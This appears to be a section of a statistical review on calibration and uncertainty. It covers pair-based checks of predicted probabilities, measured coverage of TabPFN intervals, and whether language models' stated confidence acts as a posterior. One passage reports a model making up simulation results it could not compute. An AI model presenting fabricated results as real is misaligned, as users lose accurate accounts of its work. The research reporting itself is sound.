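If the pair predictor is calibrated, the true probability lies within √(V/0.05) of the stated one in at least 95% of cases. This gives an interval with guaranteed coverage for an unknown quantity, and it does not require a correct model of how the outcomes arise. However, the interval can be wider than necessary. For a half-width of ten percentage points, V must be at most 0.0005, which is a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If the distribution were normal with that standard deviation, a half-width of 4.4 points would be enough. The coverage is an average over cases and is not guaranteed for each case separately.

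A second theorem drops the assumption that the predictor is calibrated. It uses held-out pairs with yes-or-no outcomes y₁ and y₂, and relies on the fact that

average of (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) = average of (p − q)².

The noise in the two outcomes is independent, so it cancels in the product, and the squared distance remains. Johnson and colleagues divide each product by the model's reported variance, which is given a small minimum to avoid division by zero. They compute an upper confidence limit for the average ratio and widen the intervals by the square root of that limit. With high probability over the choice of held-out pairs, the widened intervals have their stated coverage for new cases from the same population.

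Pair training was tested on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The share of people who chose a label counts as its true probability. A harder version of the test adds classes and scrambles the middle of each picture. The table compares a pair-trained network with an ensemble of eight separately trained networks, whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. All values are sums over the classes.

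| Method | Photographs | Stated variance | Actual squared distance | Event calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Original | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.03 |
| Ensemble | Harder | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.03 |
| Pair-trained network | Original | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.02 |
| Pair-trained network | Harder | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.04 |

The two methods were equally accurate on the original photographs. On the harder ones, the ensemble's probabilities were much further from the truth, but the disagreement among its members and its event calibration error did not change. The pair-trained network's stated variance rose with the actual distance from the truth.

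Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model on randomly worded true statements about the digits of π. The model had not learned the 2,506th digit, and showing it the statement that this digit is spelled "seven" made it about ten times as likely to produce that statement. By their theorem, the probability before divided by the probability after is an upper limit on how often the model produces statements that are never correct. The limit usually held in the experiment, but some ratios exceeded 1, and in rare cases they were enormous. A ratio above 1 is impossible for a model that is calibrated over all possible pairs of sentences, which is a demanding requirement.

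### Work that builds on pairs

Two outcomes per case are enough to estimate the mean and variance of the true probabilities, but not the rest of their distribution. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) extend the method to k outcomes, which are enough to estimate the first k moments (the averages of p, p² and so on up to the k-th power). As k grows, the estimated distribution approaches the true one at a rate of 1/√k. They note that this test applies to any system that reports a distribution over probabilities, including a Bayesian posterior from a misspecified model. However, the number of examples their procedure needs to adjust an existing model grows exponentially with k.

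Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, return to pairs and ask how many are needed to measure second-order calibration. Without some restriction, more data may not help in the worst case, because a predictor can give a slightly different answer for every input, leaving no two comparable. They therefore add a little random noise to the predictor's stated probability and variance, which blends neighbouring answers. The measurement error then shrinks at a rate of roughly 1/√n with n pairs, and they prove that no method can do much better.

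The same measurements can be used to correct a predictor. Ciosek and colleagues deliberately trained 20 networks on only 24 examples, so that their disagreement had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true variance. After an adjustment based on 20,000 pairs, the correlation rose to 0.74 and the second-order calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.04. This guarantee applies to the predictor with the added noise, so a developer would have to deploy that version.

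They also used real votes on the sentiment of 300 short texts about the weather. The task was to find texts on which two new voters would disagree, when only 5% of the texts could be checked. Their method found 46 disagreements per 100 texts checked, compared with 31 when they adjusted only the stated probability and 50 if they had had perfect knowledge. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because they constructed the predictor's outputs so that neither the probability nor the second number was useful alone.

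Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a criterion that needs only one outcome per case. Among all cases for which a system reports the same distribution over probabilities, the frequency of the event should equal the mean of that distribution. This is stricter than event calibration because it can detect a system whose 50% forecasts are right on average but too high when the reported spread is wide. Hoarau also proves that when a system meets this criterion, the spread gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives. But a system that reports "exactly 50%" for the oppositely biased coins meets the criterion, and so does one that reports a wide spread for fair coins, so the criterion cannot replace pairs for measuring the distance from the true probability.

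Ensembles don't need pairs either, but their disagreement doesn't measure any error that all members share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find that disagreement accounts for a larger fraction of the avoidable loss in larger language models, because the shared error falls faster with size than the disagreement does. The size of that fraction depends on the lowest loss any model could reach, for which their estimates range from 0.26 to 0.33 nats (units of log loss) per byte of text.

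### What would settle the point for a given system

Checking stated event probabilities requires a record of outcomes from the population where people will use the system, with enough cases in each group that matters. Estimating how far the stated probabilities typically are from the true ones also requires pairs of independent outcomes that share the same true probability. If the stated probabilities are near 50%, it takes about 2,500 pairs to distinguish a typical distance of ten percentage points from zero by two standard errors.

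The pairs must be independent outcomes of the same process. Two doctors' opinions on one X-ray show how often doctors would recommend a cast, not how likely the patient is to need one. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that some outcomes, such as a patient's health, happen only once. With only one outcome per case, the data cannot distinguish an ambiguous case from one that the system has not learned to predict, unless the system can tell the cases apart by other means.

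For a question with a fixed answer, such as the capital of a country, a second outcome adds no information because it is always the same as the first. The true probability that a given answer is correct is 0 or 1. If a well-calibrated system states 80%, the variance of the true probability is 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16, and all the uncertainty is epistemic. Event calibration is then enough for second-order calibration, although a better-informed system could still give probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

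None of these records would reveal the error in the ministry's interval for the national average, since the model predicts individual pupils well. The analyst would have to compare whole schools. If the ministry repeatedly divides the 50 schools into two random halves, the squared difference between the halves' averages will be about 4.8 times what the model predicts, give or take a fifth. Dividing the pupils at random, regardless of school, would show no discrepancy. Checking an AI system's interval for an average therefore requires knowing which observations share an influence, and a file of 1,000 scores without school names doesn't show this.

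## Whether pretrained prediction models are accurate enough: measured coverage

For a normal or Poisson engine, we can calculate coverage from a formula. Nobody can do this for a large network, so researchers measure coverage on datasets from sources whose target quantity they know. Most of these tests use TabPFN.

### What the training guarantees

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network, meaning that it was trained on synthetic datasets of the kind described earlier, each generated by a randomly drawn process. In training, the network receives some complete rows of a dataset and the inputs of one more row, and outputs a probability distribution for that row's label. For numerical labels, it divides the range into bins and gives each bin a probability. After training, a user supplies a real table as input, and the network makes its predictions without changing its weights.

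Suppose the synthetic datasets are coin tosses, and the program draws each coin's chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1. Among all training sequences with exactly five heads in the first 32 tosses, about 18% have heads on the next toss. The network therefore minimises its log loss by predicting 18% in those cases, which is also what Bayes' rule gives with a uniform prior. Ng and colleagues trace the general result, that Bayesian predictions have the lowest average loss, to a 1975 paper by Aitchison.

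That average is over the synthetic datasets, not the user's. If all the user's coins come from a mint that keeps the chance of heads between 40% and 60%, the right prediction after five heads in 32 tosses is about 43%, but the network gives 18%. With more tosses, the two predictions would converge. In a table with many columns and few rows, the choice of training data can matter for much longer, because the rows are compatible with many different relationships between the columns.

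### Thirty tests of TabPFN as an engine

The most extensive tests are of TabMGP, the method in which Ng and colleagues resample from TabPFN and fit a regression to each completed table. They drew 100 datasets from each of 11 synthetic and 19 real data sources. For each dataset, they built a joint 95% set, an ellipsoid that should contain all the true regression coefficients at once.

The paper compares TabMGP with several other methods, including the Bayesian bootstrap and a copula method, which updates a smooth distribution after each draw by a fixed formula that satisfies the martingale condition. Another method uses a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with a variance derived from the curvature of the loss, and does no resampling. The table gives the range of coverage within each group of tests.

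| Regression and data | Tests | Rows per dataset | TabMGP | Bayesian bootstrap | Copula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, synthetic | 7 | 20 | 99–100% | 46–66% | 97–100% | 98–100% |
| Linear, real | 9 | 20–100 | 90–100% | 66–95% | 63–100% | 98–100% |
| Logistic, synthetic | 4 | 100 | 78–91% | 78–91% | 100% | 96–100% |
| Logistic, real, two classes | 8 | 50–100 | 87–100% | 88–100% | 100% | 93–100% |
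| Logistic, real, five classes | 2 | 200 | 93–97% | 68–79% | not applied | 88–91% |

TabMGP did well on real data, where its sets were usually smaller than those of the normal approximation. For each single coefficient, Ng and colleagues also picked the method with the narrowest interval among those with at least 95% coverage, or the method with the highest coverage if none reached 95%. They picked TabMGP for 152 of 293 coefficients and the copula method for 100.

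A further comparison, with an ordinary Bayesian posterior, makes TabMGP look better than it should. That posterior's prior is the normal approximation computed from the same data, so the data count twice and the posterior variance is about half what it should be. With half the correct variance, a joint 95% set for 40 coefficients has a calculated coverage of 7%. On a wine dataset with 40 coefficients, coverage was 9% for this posterior and 93% for TabMGP. With a vague prior, the ordinary posterior's coverage was 98%, but its total variance was three times TabMGP's.

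### What these tests can show

With 100 datasets, the standard error of a coverage of 95% is about two percentage points. TabMGP's coverage was within two standard errors of 95% in 14 of the 30 tests, too low in five, and 100% in the other eleven. If the true coverage were 95%, a test would show 100% only 0.6% of the time, so the sets were too large in most of those eleven tests. In a summary for general readers, Ng and colleagues write that TabMGP "usually produced reliable" uncertainty estimates, which is fair only if sets that are too large count as reliable.

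In the synthetic linear test with normal noise, TabMGP's credible sets are too wide, though much closer to the right width than those of the normal approximation. For typical coefficients, the noise accounts for about a ninth of the outcome's variance, and the least-squares estimates have a total variance of about 0.15. TabMGP's posterior has a total variance of 0.45, which is about three times too large. The normal approximation has a total variance of 1.31, because its linear model assumes a noise variance of 1 even though Ng and colleagues had rescaled the outcome to have a total variance of 1.

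In the synthetic logistic tests, the sets are too small. Even in a test where the logistic model is exactly right, TabMGP covers only 84% of the time, compared with 96% for the normal approximation. Part of the reason may be that the runs stop after 500 imagined rows. With 100 real rows, this omits a sixth of the posterior variance, which by calculation would lower the coverage of an otherwise perfect joint set for the 11 coefficients to about 87%. But Ng and colleagues tried up to 1,000 imagined rows in the other three tests and found that coverage was largely stable after 750, so stopping early is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

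The true distribution is unknown in the real-data tests, so Ng and colleagues treat the whole dataset as the population. They fit the regression to all its rows, treat the resulting coefficients as the true ones, and draw small samples without replacement. Such samples vary less than samples from an unlimited population. For example, drawing 200 rows from a dataset of 1,350 yeast proteins reduces the sampling variance by 15%, so a joint set with exactly 95% coverage in an unlimited population would have about 99% coverage in this test. The effect is smaller in the other 18 datasets, where the samples contain less than a tenth of the rows.

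Ng and colleagues also stratified many of the samples, keeping the shares of certain categories close to those in the whole dataset. If a third of the rows in the dataset are positive and so are a third of the rows in every sample, the sample rate always equals the true rate, and any interval around it contains the true rate. Stratification affects regression coefficients less, but it still tends to raise their coverage. In practice, analysts rarely get samples matched to their population in this way.

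A more serious limitation is that no sample had more than 200 rows. Suppose TabPFN's estimate of the target quantity is a tenth of a standard deviation too high, as in the example of the eleven-stage job. With 50 rows, an interval of the correct width would then have 89% coverage, which is hard to distinguish from 95% in 100 trials. If the interval were slightly too wide, the error would not show at all. The loss of coverage would become obvious only in larger samples.

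The results also apply only to the version and settings that Ng and colleagues tested. Their version of TabPFN learned only from synthetic data, whereas the developers tuned later versions on real datasets. Ng and colleagues also turned off a default setting that sharpens TabPFN's predictions by dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by 0.9. For a normal engine that takes its variance from the data so far, this setting would reduce the variance of each draw by 10%. Over a long run this error would compound as in the earlier simulations, and a 95% set for the mean would have about 92% coverage.

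### Intervals from the network's updates

Fortini and colleagues apply TabPFN to a different quantity, the probability that the outcome for a case with given inputs falls below a threshold. They estimate the posterior variance from the network's successive updates, using the formula given earlier.

The formula works well for the better trained of the two coin-toss transformers. After 200 tosses of a coin with a 30% chance of heads, it gives a normal distribution that closely matches the exact posterior. For coins that almost always land the same way, the less trained transformer changed its predictions too little, and the formula gave 30% to 50% of the correct variance. By the coverage rule, a 95% set with that variance would cover the true value 72% to 83% of the time.

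For TabPFN itself, they simulated data with ten inputs and measured coverage at 100 test points. Coverage can be measured at each point separately or as how often the band contains the truth at all 100 points at once. The table compares their formula with the copula method from *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, which uses TabPFN only for the first prediction. Each result comes from 50 datasets, and the nominal level is 95%.

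| Data | Rows | Formula, single points | Formula, all points | Average width, single points | Copula, single points | Copula, all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 | 97% | 88% | 0.39 | 98% | 100% |
| Linear | 500 | 99% | 100% | 0.30 | 99% | 100% |
| Linear | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| Poisson | 200 | 87% | 48% | 0.07 | 30% | 10% |
| Poisson | 500 | 90% | 62% | 0.07 | 12% | 0% |
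| Poisson | 1,000 | 98% | 96% | 0.10 | 7% | 0% |

With the formula, coverage at all points of the Poisson data rises from 48% to 96%, which is closer to the nominal level. Some of this improvement comes from wider bands rather than more accurate predictions. The bands widen as the data increase, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink.

The Poisson target, the probability that a count is at most two standard deviations above its mean, is also unusually hard. Because counts are whole numbers, this probability jumps as the mean changes. For example, it is 92% when the mean is just below 1 and 98% when the mean is 1. A network that smooths over the jump is wrong on both sides of it, and a band that must hold at all points has to allow for both errors.

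Sets that are too large are easier to detect at a nominal level of 80% than at higher levels, because coverage has more room to exceed the nominal level. Across five kinds of data, Fortini and colleagues' bands cover single points 69% to 85% of the time with 200 rows and 84% to 96% with 1,000. The bands are thus mostly too narrow or about right with 200 rows and too wide with 1,000.

Fortini and colleagues did not test whether TabPFN meets the conditions of their theorem. They also could not estimate how fast the network's uncertainty shrinks, so they assumed a rate of 1/√n. If the rate were instead 1/n^0.4, their formula would give two thirds of the correct variance, and a 95% band would have 89% coverage.

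These bands can be unreliable far from the data. In two classification examples, TabPFN gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes in regions without training points, and the formula gives little epistemic uncertainty there. The formula adds up changes in the prediction as the network receives new rows, so if the prediction at a distant point stays near 50% whatever the rows are, the band around 50% is narrow. Fortini and colleagues suggest that this could help in searches that should stay close to known cases, such as the design of non-toxic molecules. But where there are no data, a narrow band around 50% is unjustified as a statement about an unknown probability. The method does better in gaps inside the range of the data, where the bands widened visibly in six of seven simulations.

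### Why the copula method failed on counts

The copula method starts from TabPFN's predicted distribution for given inputs. It draws an outcome from this distribution, mixes in a smooth bump centred on that outcome, and repeats. Giving the bump a smaller share at each step makes the final distribution vary less between runs and the credible interval narrower.

In the Poisson test the intervals shrank to almost zero width, and coverage at single points fell to 7%. Fortini and colleagues blame the Gaussian copula, the formula that determines the bump's shape, but their settings may have contributed. They tuned the bump's width to the data. Nagler and Rügamer, who designed the method, advise against such tuning and use a fixed, very narrow width. The convergence theory also assumes a continuous predicted distribution, which describes counts poorly. Ng and colleagues adapted the same method to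 regression coefficients with mixed results, including 17% coverage on a dataset of buildings' energy use.

Nagler and Rügamer's own simulations, which use normal noise, are more favourable. Their 90% intervals had about the right coverage, though it fell to around 80% in some tests with 50 rows. But the method's design largely determines how fast the intervals shrink. With ten inputs, the posterior's spread falls like n^(−0.13), so going from 200 to 1,000 rows narrows it by only about 19%. Nagler and Rügamer chose this slow rate to allow for the errors of flexible predictors with many inputs. When they used the 1/t updates that are standard for simple averages, coverage was far too low. Good coverage with this method is therefore evidence for the chosen rate as well as for TabPFN.

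Their tests on real data use a weaker standard of truth. They trained TabPFN on 20% of each dataset and checked whether the interval contained the prediction of a second TabPFN trained on the other 80%. For the 90% quantile, between 79% and 99% of intervals contained it. This test measures how far the prediction would move with more data, which is only part of its distance from the truth. If TabPFN puts upper quantiles too low for a certain kind of data, the second TabPFN will tend to do the same, and the test won't reveal the error.

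### Treatment effects

Bias is a particular concern when researchers estimate the effect of a treatment from records rather than from a randomised experiment. If a hospital gives a drug mainly to its sickest patients, for example, a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients makes the drug look worse than it is. The difference between the true average effect and the result of this comparison measures the confounding. An analyst can correct for it if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

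Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, took the training distributions of TabPFN and two networks built for causal questions, and generated 512 datasets from each. (TabPFN's training data have no treatments, so they added treatments in a similar style.) The amount of confounding was concentrated around zero in all three cases. Training on such data gives a network a prior that favours little confounding, which can bias its estimates towards the simple comparison of treated and untreated groups.

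The bias may disappear as data accumulate, but too slowly for good coverage. For example, if the bias shrinks like n^(−1/4) and the posterior standard deviation like n^(−1/2), the bias grows relative to the width of a 95% credible set. A bias of half a standard deviation at 100 rows becomes 1.6 standard deviations at 10,000, and the set's coverage falls from 92% to 65%.

Melnychuk and colleagues correct each posterior draw by adding the average over patients of

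(a − π) / (π(1 − π)) · (y − μ),

where a is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, π is the patient's estimated chance of treatment, y is the outcome, and μ is the predicted outcome under the treatment the patient actually received. If a treated patient had a 10% chance of treatment and did better than predicted by two points, the correction adds 20 points to the sum. Treated patients of this kind are rare, so each one stands for ten similar patients. The correction removes the effect of the prior in large samples if the error in the outcome predictions multiplied by the error in 1/π shrinks faster than 1/√n. Two moderately accurate models can therefore be enough.

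The test used 40 synthetic datasets with strong confounding. For each dataset, the share of the posterior below the true effect was computed. If the posterior is calibrated, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives their largest departure from an even spread, which is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 at worst. With 40 datasets, a calibrated posterior rarely produces a departure above 0.21 by chance.

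| Rows used for training | TabPFN, uncorrected | TabPFN, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

The correction greatly improves the posterior at 500 and 1,000 rows but makes it worse at 5,000 and 10,000. Melnychuk and colleagues write that it always improves on the uncorrected versions up to 5,000 rows, but their results at 5,000 contradict this. They attribute the deterioration to TabPFN's poor estimates of the chance of treatment when that chance is close to 0 or 1. Small errors matter there because the correction divides by the estimate. If the true chance is 10% and TabPFN estimates 5%, a treated patient's weight doubles from 10 to 20.

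No version was calibrated at any sample size in this test. But on a benchmark of infant health data with very little confounding, both the corrected and the uncorrected posteriors departed from an even spread by no more than chance would explain. This fits the argument about the prior, since the networks did well on data with as little confounding as their training data. The uncorrected results also improved steadily with sample size, so the data seem to override the prior eventually, though 10,000 rows were not enough.

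### Networks that output the posterior itself

Some scientific simulators, such as those for epidemics, can generate data for any parameter value but give no formula for the likelihood. In neural posterior estimation, scientists draw many parameter values from a prior, simulate a dataset for each, and train a network to output a distribution over the parameter given the data. As with TabPFN, the exact Bayesian answer, here the posterior under the simulator, has the lowest average log loss.

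Such a network can fail because it approximates that posterior badly or because the simulator is wrong. To check the approximation, researchers draw new parameter values from the prior, simulate data from them, and count how often the network's credible sets contain the original values. *A Trust Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans and colleagues, 2022) reports such tests on the main families of methods and finds that all of them could produce overconfident posteriors. Combining several networks made the results more reliable.

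A network can score perfectly on this test even if the simulator is wrong, because the test data come from the simulator too. Suppose the simulator draws 100 normal observations with an unknown mean and variance 1, but the real observations have variance 4. If a well-trained network receives only the average of the observations, it gives the same posterior as Bayes' rule. The 95% sets from both then cover the mean 95% of the time in simulations but only 67% of the time on real data.

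A network that receives all 100 observations can do even worse. The exact posterior under the simulator depends only on the average, but the network has to learn to ignore everything else, using only datasets like those in training. In the simulations, the sample variance is close to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so a real dataset with a sample variance of 4 is 21 standard deviations away. Training does not ensure that the network's output is accurate for such a dataset, and its posterior could have the wrong centre as well as the wrong width. The analyst could detect the problem in this example by comparing the sample variance with the simulations, but a discrepancy in a feature that nobody thinks to compare is harder to detect.

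### What better tests would need

The best way to check whether trained networks are accurate enough would be to test them on larger samples, which would expose a fixed bias. TabPFN accepts up to 10,000 rows, and one of Ng and colleagues' datasets, on skin colour in images, has 245,057. A sample of 5,000 rows would be only 2% of that dataset, so drawing without replacement would hardly affect the results. If coverage stayed near the nominal level as the samples grew from 50 to 5,000 rows, this would be good evidence that TabPFN is accurate enough for that target. If coverage fell steadily, the likely cause would be a bias.

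Computing time is an obstacle to measuring coverage. TabMGP takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor to produce one posterior draw for a numerical outcome, even with the small samples used so far. A test with 100 datasets and 100 draws for each takes about 23 days of processor time, although many processors can share the work. With 100 datasets, the standard error of the measured coverage is two percentage points, and halving it would take four times as much processor time.

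The tests should also include several nominal levels, since 95% sets leave little room to detect excess width. They should cover targets such as upper quantiles, for which simpler engines failed. Ideally, someone other than the network's developers would choose the data sources, including some that differ from the synthetic training data in known ways. For treatment effects, a large randomised trial can provide an estimate that needs no correction for confounding, and researchers can check whether intervals computed from records of similar patients are consistent with it.

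Measured coverage is an average over datasets from the chosen sources. TabPFN's output does not show whether a user's own table resembles those datasets, so the user has to judge that.

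## Whether a language model's stated confidence is a posterior at all

TabPFN is trained to match Bayesian predictions on synthetic data. By contrast, when a language model writes "I am 95% sure", the number may come from a probability distribution over possible answers, or the phrase may just be what usually follows an answer of that kind. The theorems about wrong models apply only in the first case.

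### Four ways to get a confidence figure

Suppose a user wants to know what year a bridge opened and how sure a language model is of its answer. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), so the user could look up the probability of "1932". The user could also sample 100 answers and count how many give 1932, ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, or ask for a range of years with a 95% chance of containing the right one.

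A language model assigns token probabilities to particular wordings, so the probability of an answer is the sum over all the ways of writing it. This sum is a posterior probability if it equals the probability of the answer given everything the model has learned, and if it changes by Bayes' rule when the prompt contains new evidence. If the prompt contains a dataset, the token probabilities only predict the next observation, and a posterior for the mean requires predictive resampling.

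Agreement among samples estimates the same totals, but it also reflects any reasoning the model writes before answering. This agreement is a posterior probability only if the model gives each answer as often as that answer is likely to be right. A model could have a 60% posterior probability for 1932 and still answer 1932 every time, because that is its best answer.

If a language model's stated percentages are posterior probabilities, they must be consistent with one another. For example, the percentages it gives for all the possible years of an event must add up to 100%. The ends of its stated intervals must be quantiles of a single distribution, so if that distribution is normal, the 99% interval is 1.57 times as wide as the 90% one. A language model could meet all these conditions and still be badly calibrated, like Dawid's coherent forecaster. But numbers that clearly violate them are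 not posterior probabilities under any statistical model, even a wrong one.

### Imagined patients

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests token probabilities with an idea from predictive resampling. Suppose a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to simulate the other 50. The order of the patients carries no information, so the predictions should satisfy the martingale condition, under which patients 51 and 100 have the same probability of recovery given the first 50 results. If the average prediction shifts as the model simulates more patients, the model has in effect added evidence that nobody collected.

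They checked two consequences of the condition. Averaged over many continuations, the imagined values should have the same mean at every step. The change from one imagined value to a later one should also be uncorrelated with the values before them. They compared each statistic with its range under a Bayesian model with a vague prior.

The models were Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old. With 50 real coin tosses and 25 imagined ones, most models stayed within the Bayesian range, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. With 100 imagined tosses, violations were more frequent. With normal data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The spread of the posterior should also shrink at a known rate as real data accumulate, but for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5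 it shrank too slowly.

Long continuations are a hard test for a model. If it has a 1% chance of losing coherence at each step, it will do so in 22% of continuations of length 25 and 63% of those of length 100. Falck and colleagues therefore used mostly short continuations and removed outliers.

They conclude that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. This doesn't settle whether credible sets built from the models' predictions would have good coverage. TabPFN also violates the martingale condition, yet its coverage was close to nominal in most tests. Coverage also depends on how large the drift is relative to the width of the set. If a coin lands heads 30% of the time and the imagined tosses push the final proportion up by five percentage points, a 95% set based on 50 real tosses covers the true proportion 88% of the time. With 500 real tosses and the same drift, the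 set is narrower and coverage falls to 32%.

### Replies and repeats

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the violations occur and measure how much they increase log loss. They prove that the extra loss from presenting examples in one arbitrary order equals the loss of the prediction averaged over all orders plus a penalty for not averaging. After 256 coin tosses, the log loss of two Qwen2.5 models was only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per toss higher than that of exact Bayesian predictions. The models' predictions were also closer to Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies.

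As with TabPFN, however, a small log loss is weak evidence about coverage. The smaller Qwen model's predictions differed from the Bayesian ones by about four percentage points on average, while after 256 tosses the posterior standard deviation is at most 3.1 points. If these errors are roughly normal, a 95% set of the right width centred on the model's prediction would cover the true probability of a fair coin about 70% of the time. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

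Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the experiment on newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, with answers to a multiple-choice question in place of the imagined data. Each model answered the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift, as did additional training.

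The settled probabilities describe how often the model would go on giving each answer. They need not match the chance that each answer is right, because repeating an answer adds no evidence about the question. Less drift did not always mean better calibration. On one set of questions, resampling with five starting answers reduced Llama's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 25 to 13 percentage points, but on another it raised the gap from 11 to 20. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale condition guarantees consistency but not calibration.

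The same idea applies to the percentages a model writes while reasoning. If a model starts at 70% and usually ends at 80%, it should have started at 80%. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well the starting belief predicts the change. A Bayesian's starting belief would not predict the change, and a positive score means that reasoning tends to entrench the initial view.

### Whether stated percentages fit together

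Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a news source is careful, and says that a claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if it is not. These numbers imply that the claim is 0.7 · 90% + 0.3 · 50% = 78% likely to be true. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) asked seven recent models for all these numbers in separate conversations. The prompts contained the evidence, such as the source's past record, and each problem had a known correct answer.

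GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between the direct answer and the one calculated from the parts. Potash also reworded some questions to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had lasting contradictions, typically of seven to nine points for probabilities near 50%. All seven models were nearly consistent when the problem was a plain calculation.

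Consistent answers were not necessarily accurate. On the log-odds scale that Potash uses, the average error of GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers was four times their average inconsistency. In every model, larger inconsistencies tended to accompany larger errors, so a user who doesn't know the right answer can still treat a large inconsistency as a warning sign.

Older and smaller models did worse on questions about future events. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for sets of stated probabilities that would let a bettor guarantee a profit. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, they found such sets in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Unlike Potash, they did not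 put the relevant evidence in the prompt, so in each conversation the model had to start from whatever it recalled.

Filbry and colleagues also gave models a complete statistical problem, with a prior over eight fictional protein classes and the probability of every experimental result. The stated posteriors were far from the exact ones when the models did not write out their reasoning. With reasoning, the best models were almost exactly right when the posterior had a formula. When the posterior required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but made up the simulation results because it could not run code. Once it could run code, its answers were close to the true posterior. A stated percentage can therefore be a posterior probability, at least when the prompt supplies the statistical model and the prior.

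### Stated intervals

In ordinary use, nobody gives a language model a prior. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) uses FermiEval, a benchmark of rough-estimate questions from a science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is an exponent of ten, 13 for the pennies. Small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave intervals for 500 test questions at nominal levels from 90% to 99.8%. (The xAI model is Grok-3-mini in the text but a version of Grok 4 in the results.) On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time.

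This coverage is measured across different questions, so it measures event calibration. It also hardly changed with the nominal level. Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation they call a perception tunnel, in which a model has a reasonable distribution over answers but uses only a randomly placed slice of it in each reply. The slice contains a share β of the probability. If the full distribution is right, an interval with nominal level c has coverage β · c, which can never exceed β.

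The table compares GPT-4o-mini's coverage with the coverage expected under this explanation and under a normal posterior that is too narrow by a constant factor, as in the coverage rule. Both calculations are fitted to give 64% coverage at the 99% level, and neither is in the paper.

| Nominal level | Stated intervals | Tunnel, calculated | Narrow posterior, calculated | Sets from token probabilities |
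|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 58% | 44% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 61% | 51% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 64% | 90% |

A narrow posterior would lose much more coverage at the lower confidence levels than the stated intervals did. The tunnel explanation fits better, but so does the explanation that the model ignores the requested level and always gives the same interval. Asking the same question repeatedly would distinguish these two explanations. Under the tunnel explanation with a β of 0.65, the lower end of a 99% interval should vary from reply to reply, between roughly the bottom of the full distribution and its 35th percentile, whereas a model with a fixed interval would give the same lower end each time.

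The last column shows the coverage of sets that Epstein and colleagues built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities for each power of ten. These sets are still too small at the higher confidence levels, but they are much better than the intervals the model wrote. Much of the error therefore arises in going from the model's own distribution to its stated interval.

Newer models also give intervals that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% prediction intervals on 1,000 numerical questions from the news, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search older articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 had 61.5%. Newer versions generally did better than their predecessors. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65%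 to 73% but did not consistently help GPT-5.1.

All 11 models gave wider intervals, relative to the size of the answer, when their estimates were further off, so the widths contain some information about uncertainty. But coverage fell as the correct answers got larger. Most models' intervals contained over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

### Stated percentages

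A language model's stated confidence can be too high or too low. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of answers were correct. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they were right 59% of the time, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

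Their test LifeEval varies the difficulty without changing the type of question. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states its confidence that the guess is correct to within a given number of years. US life tables supply the true probability. For a margin of one year, the average stated confidence was 34% and the true probability 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they were 81% and 92%.

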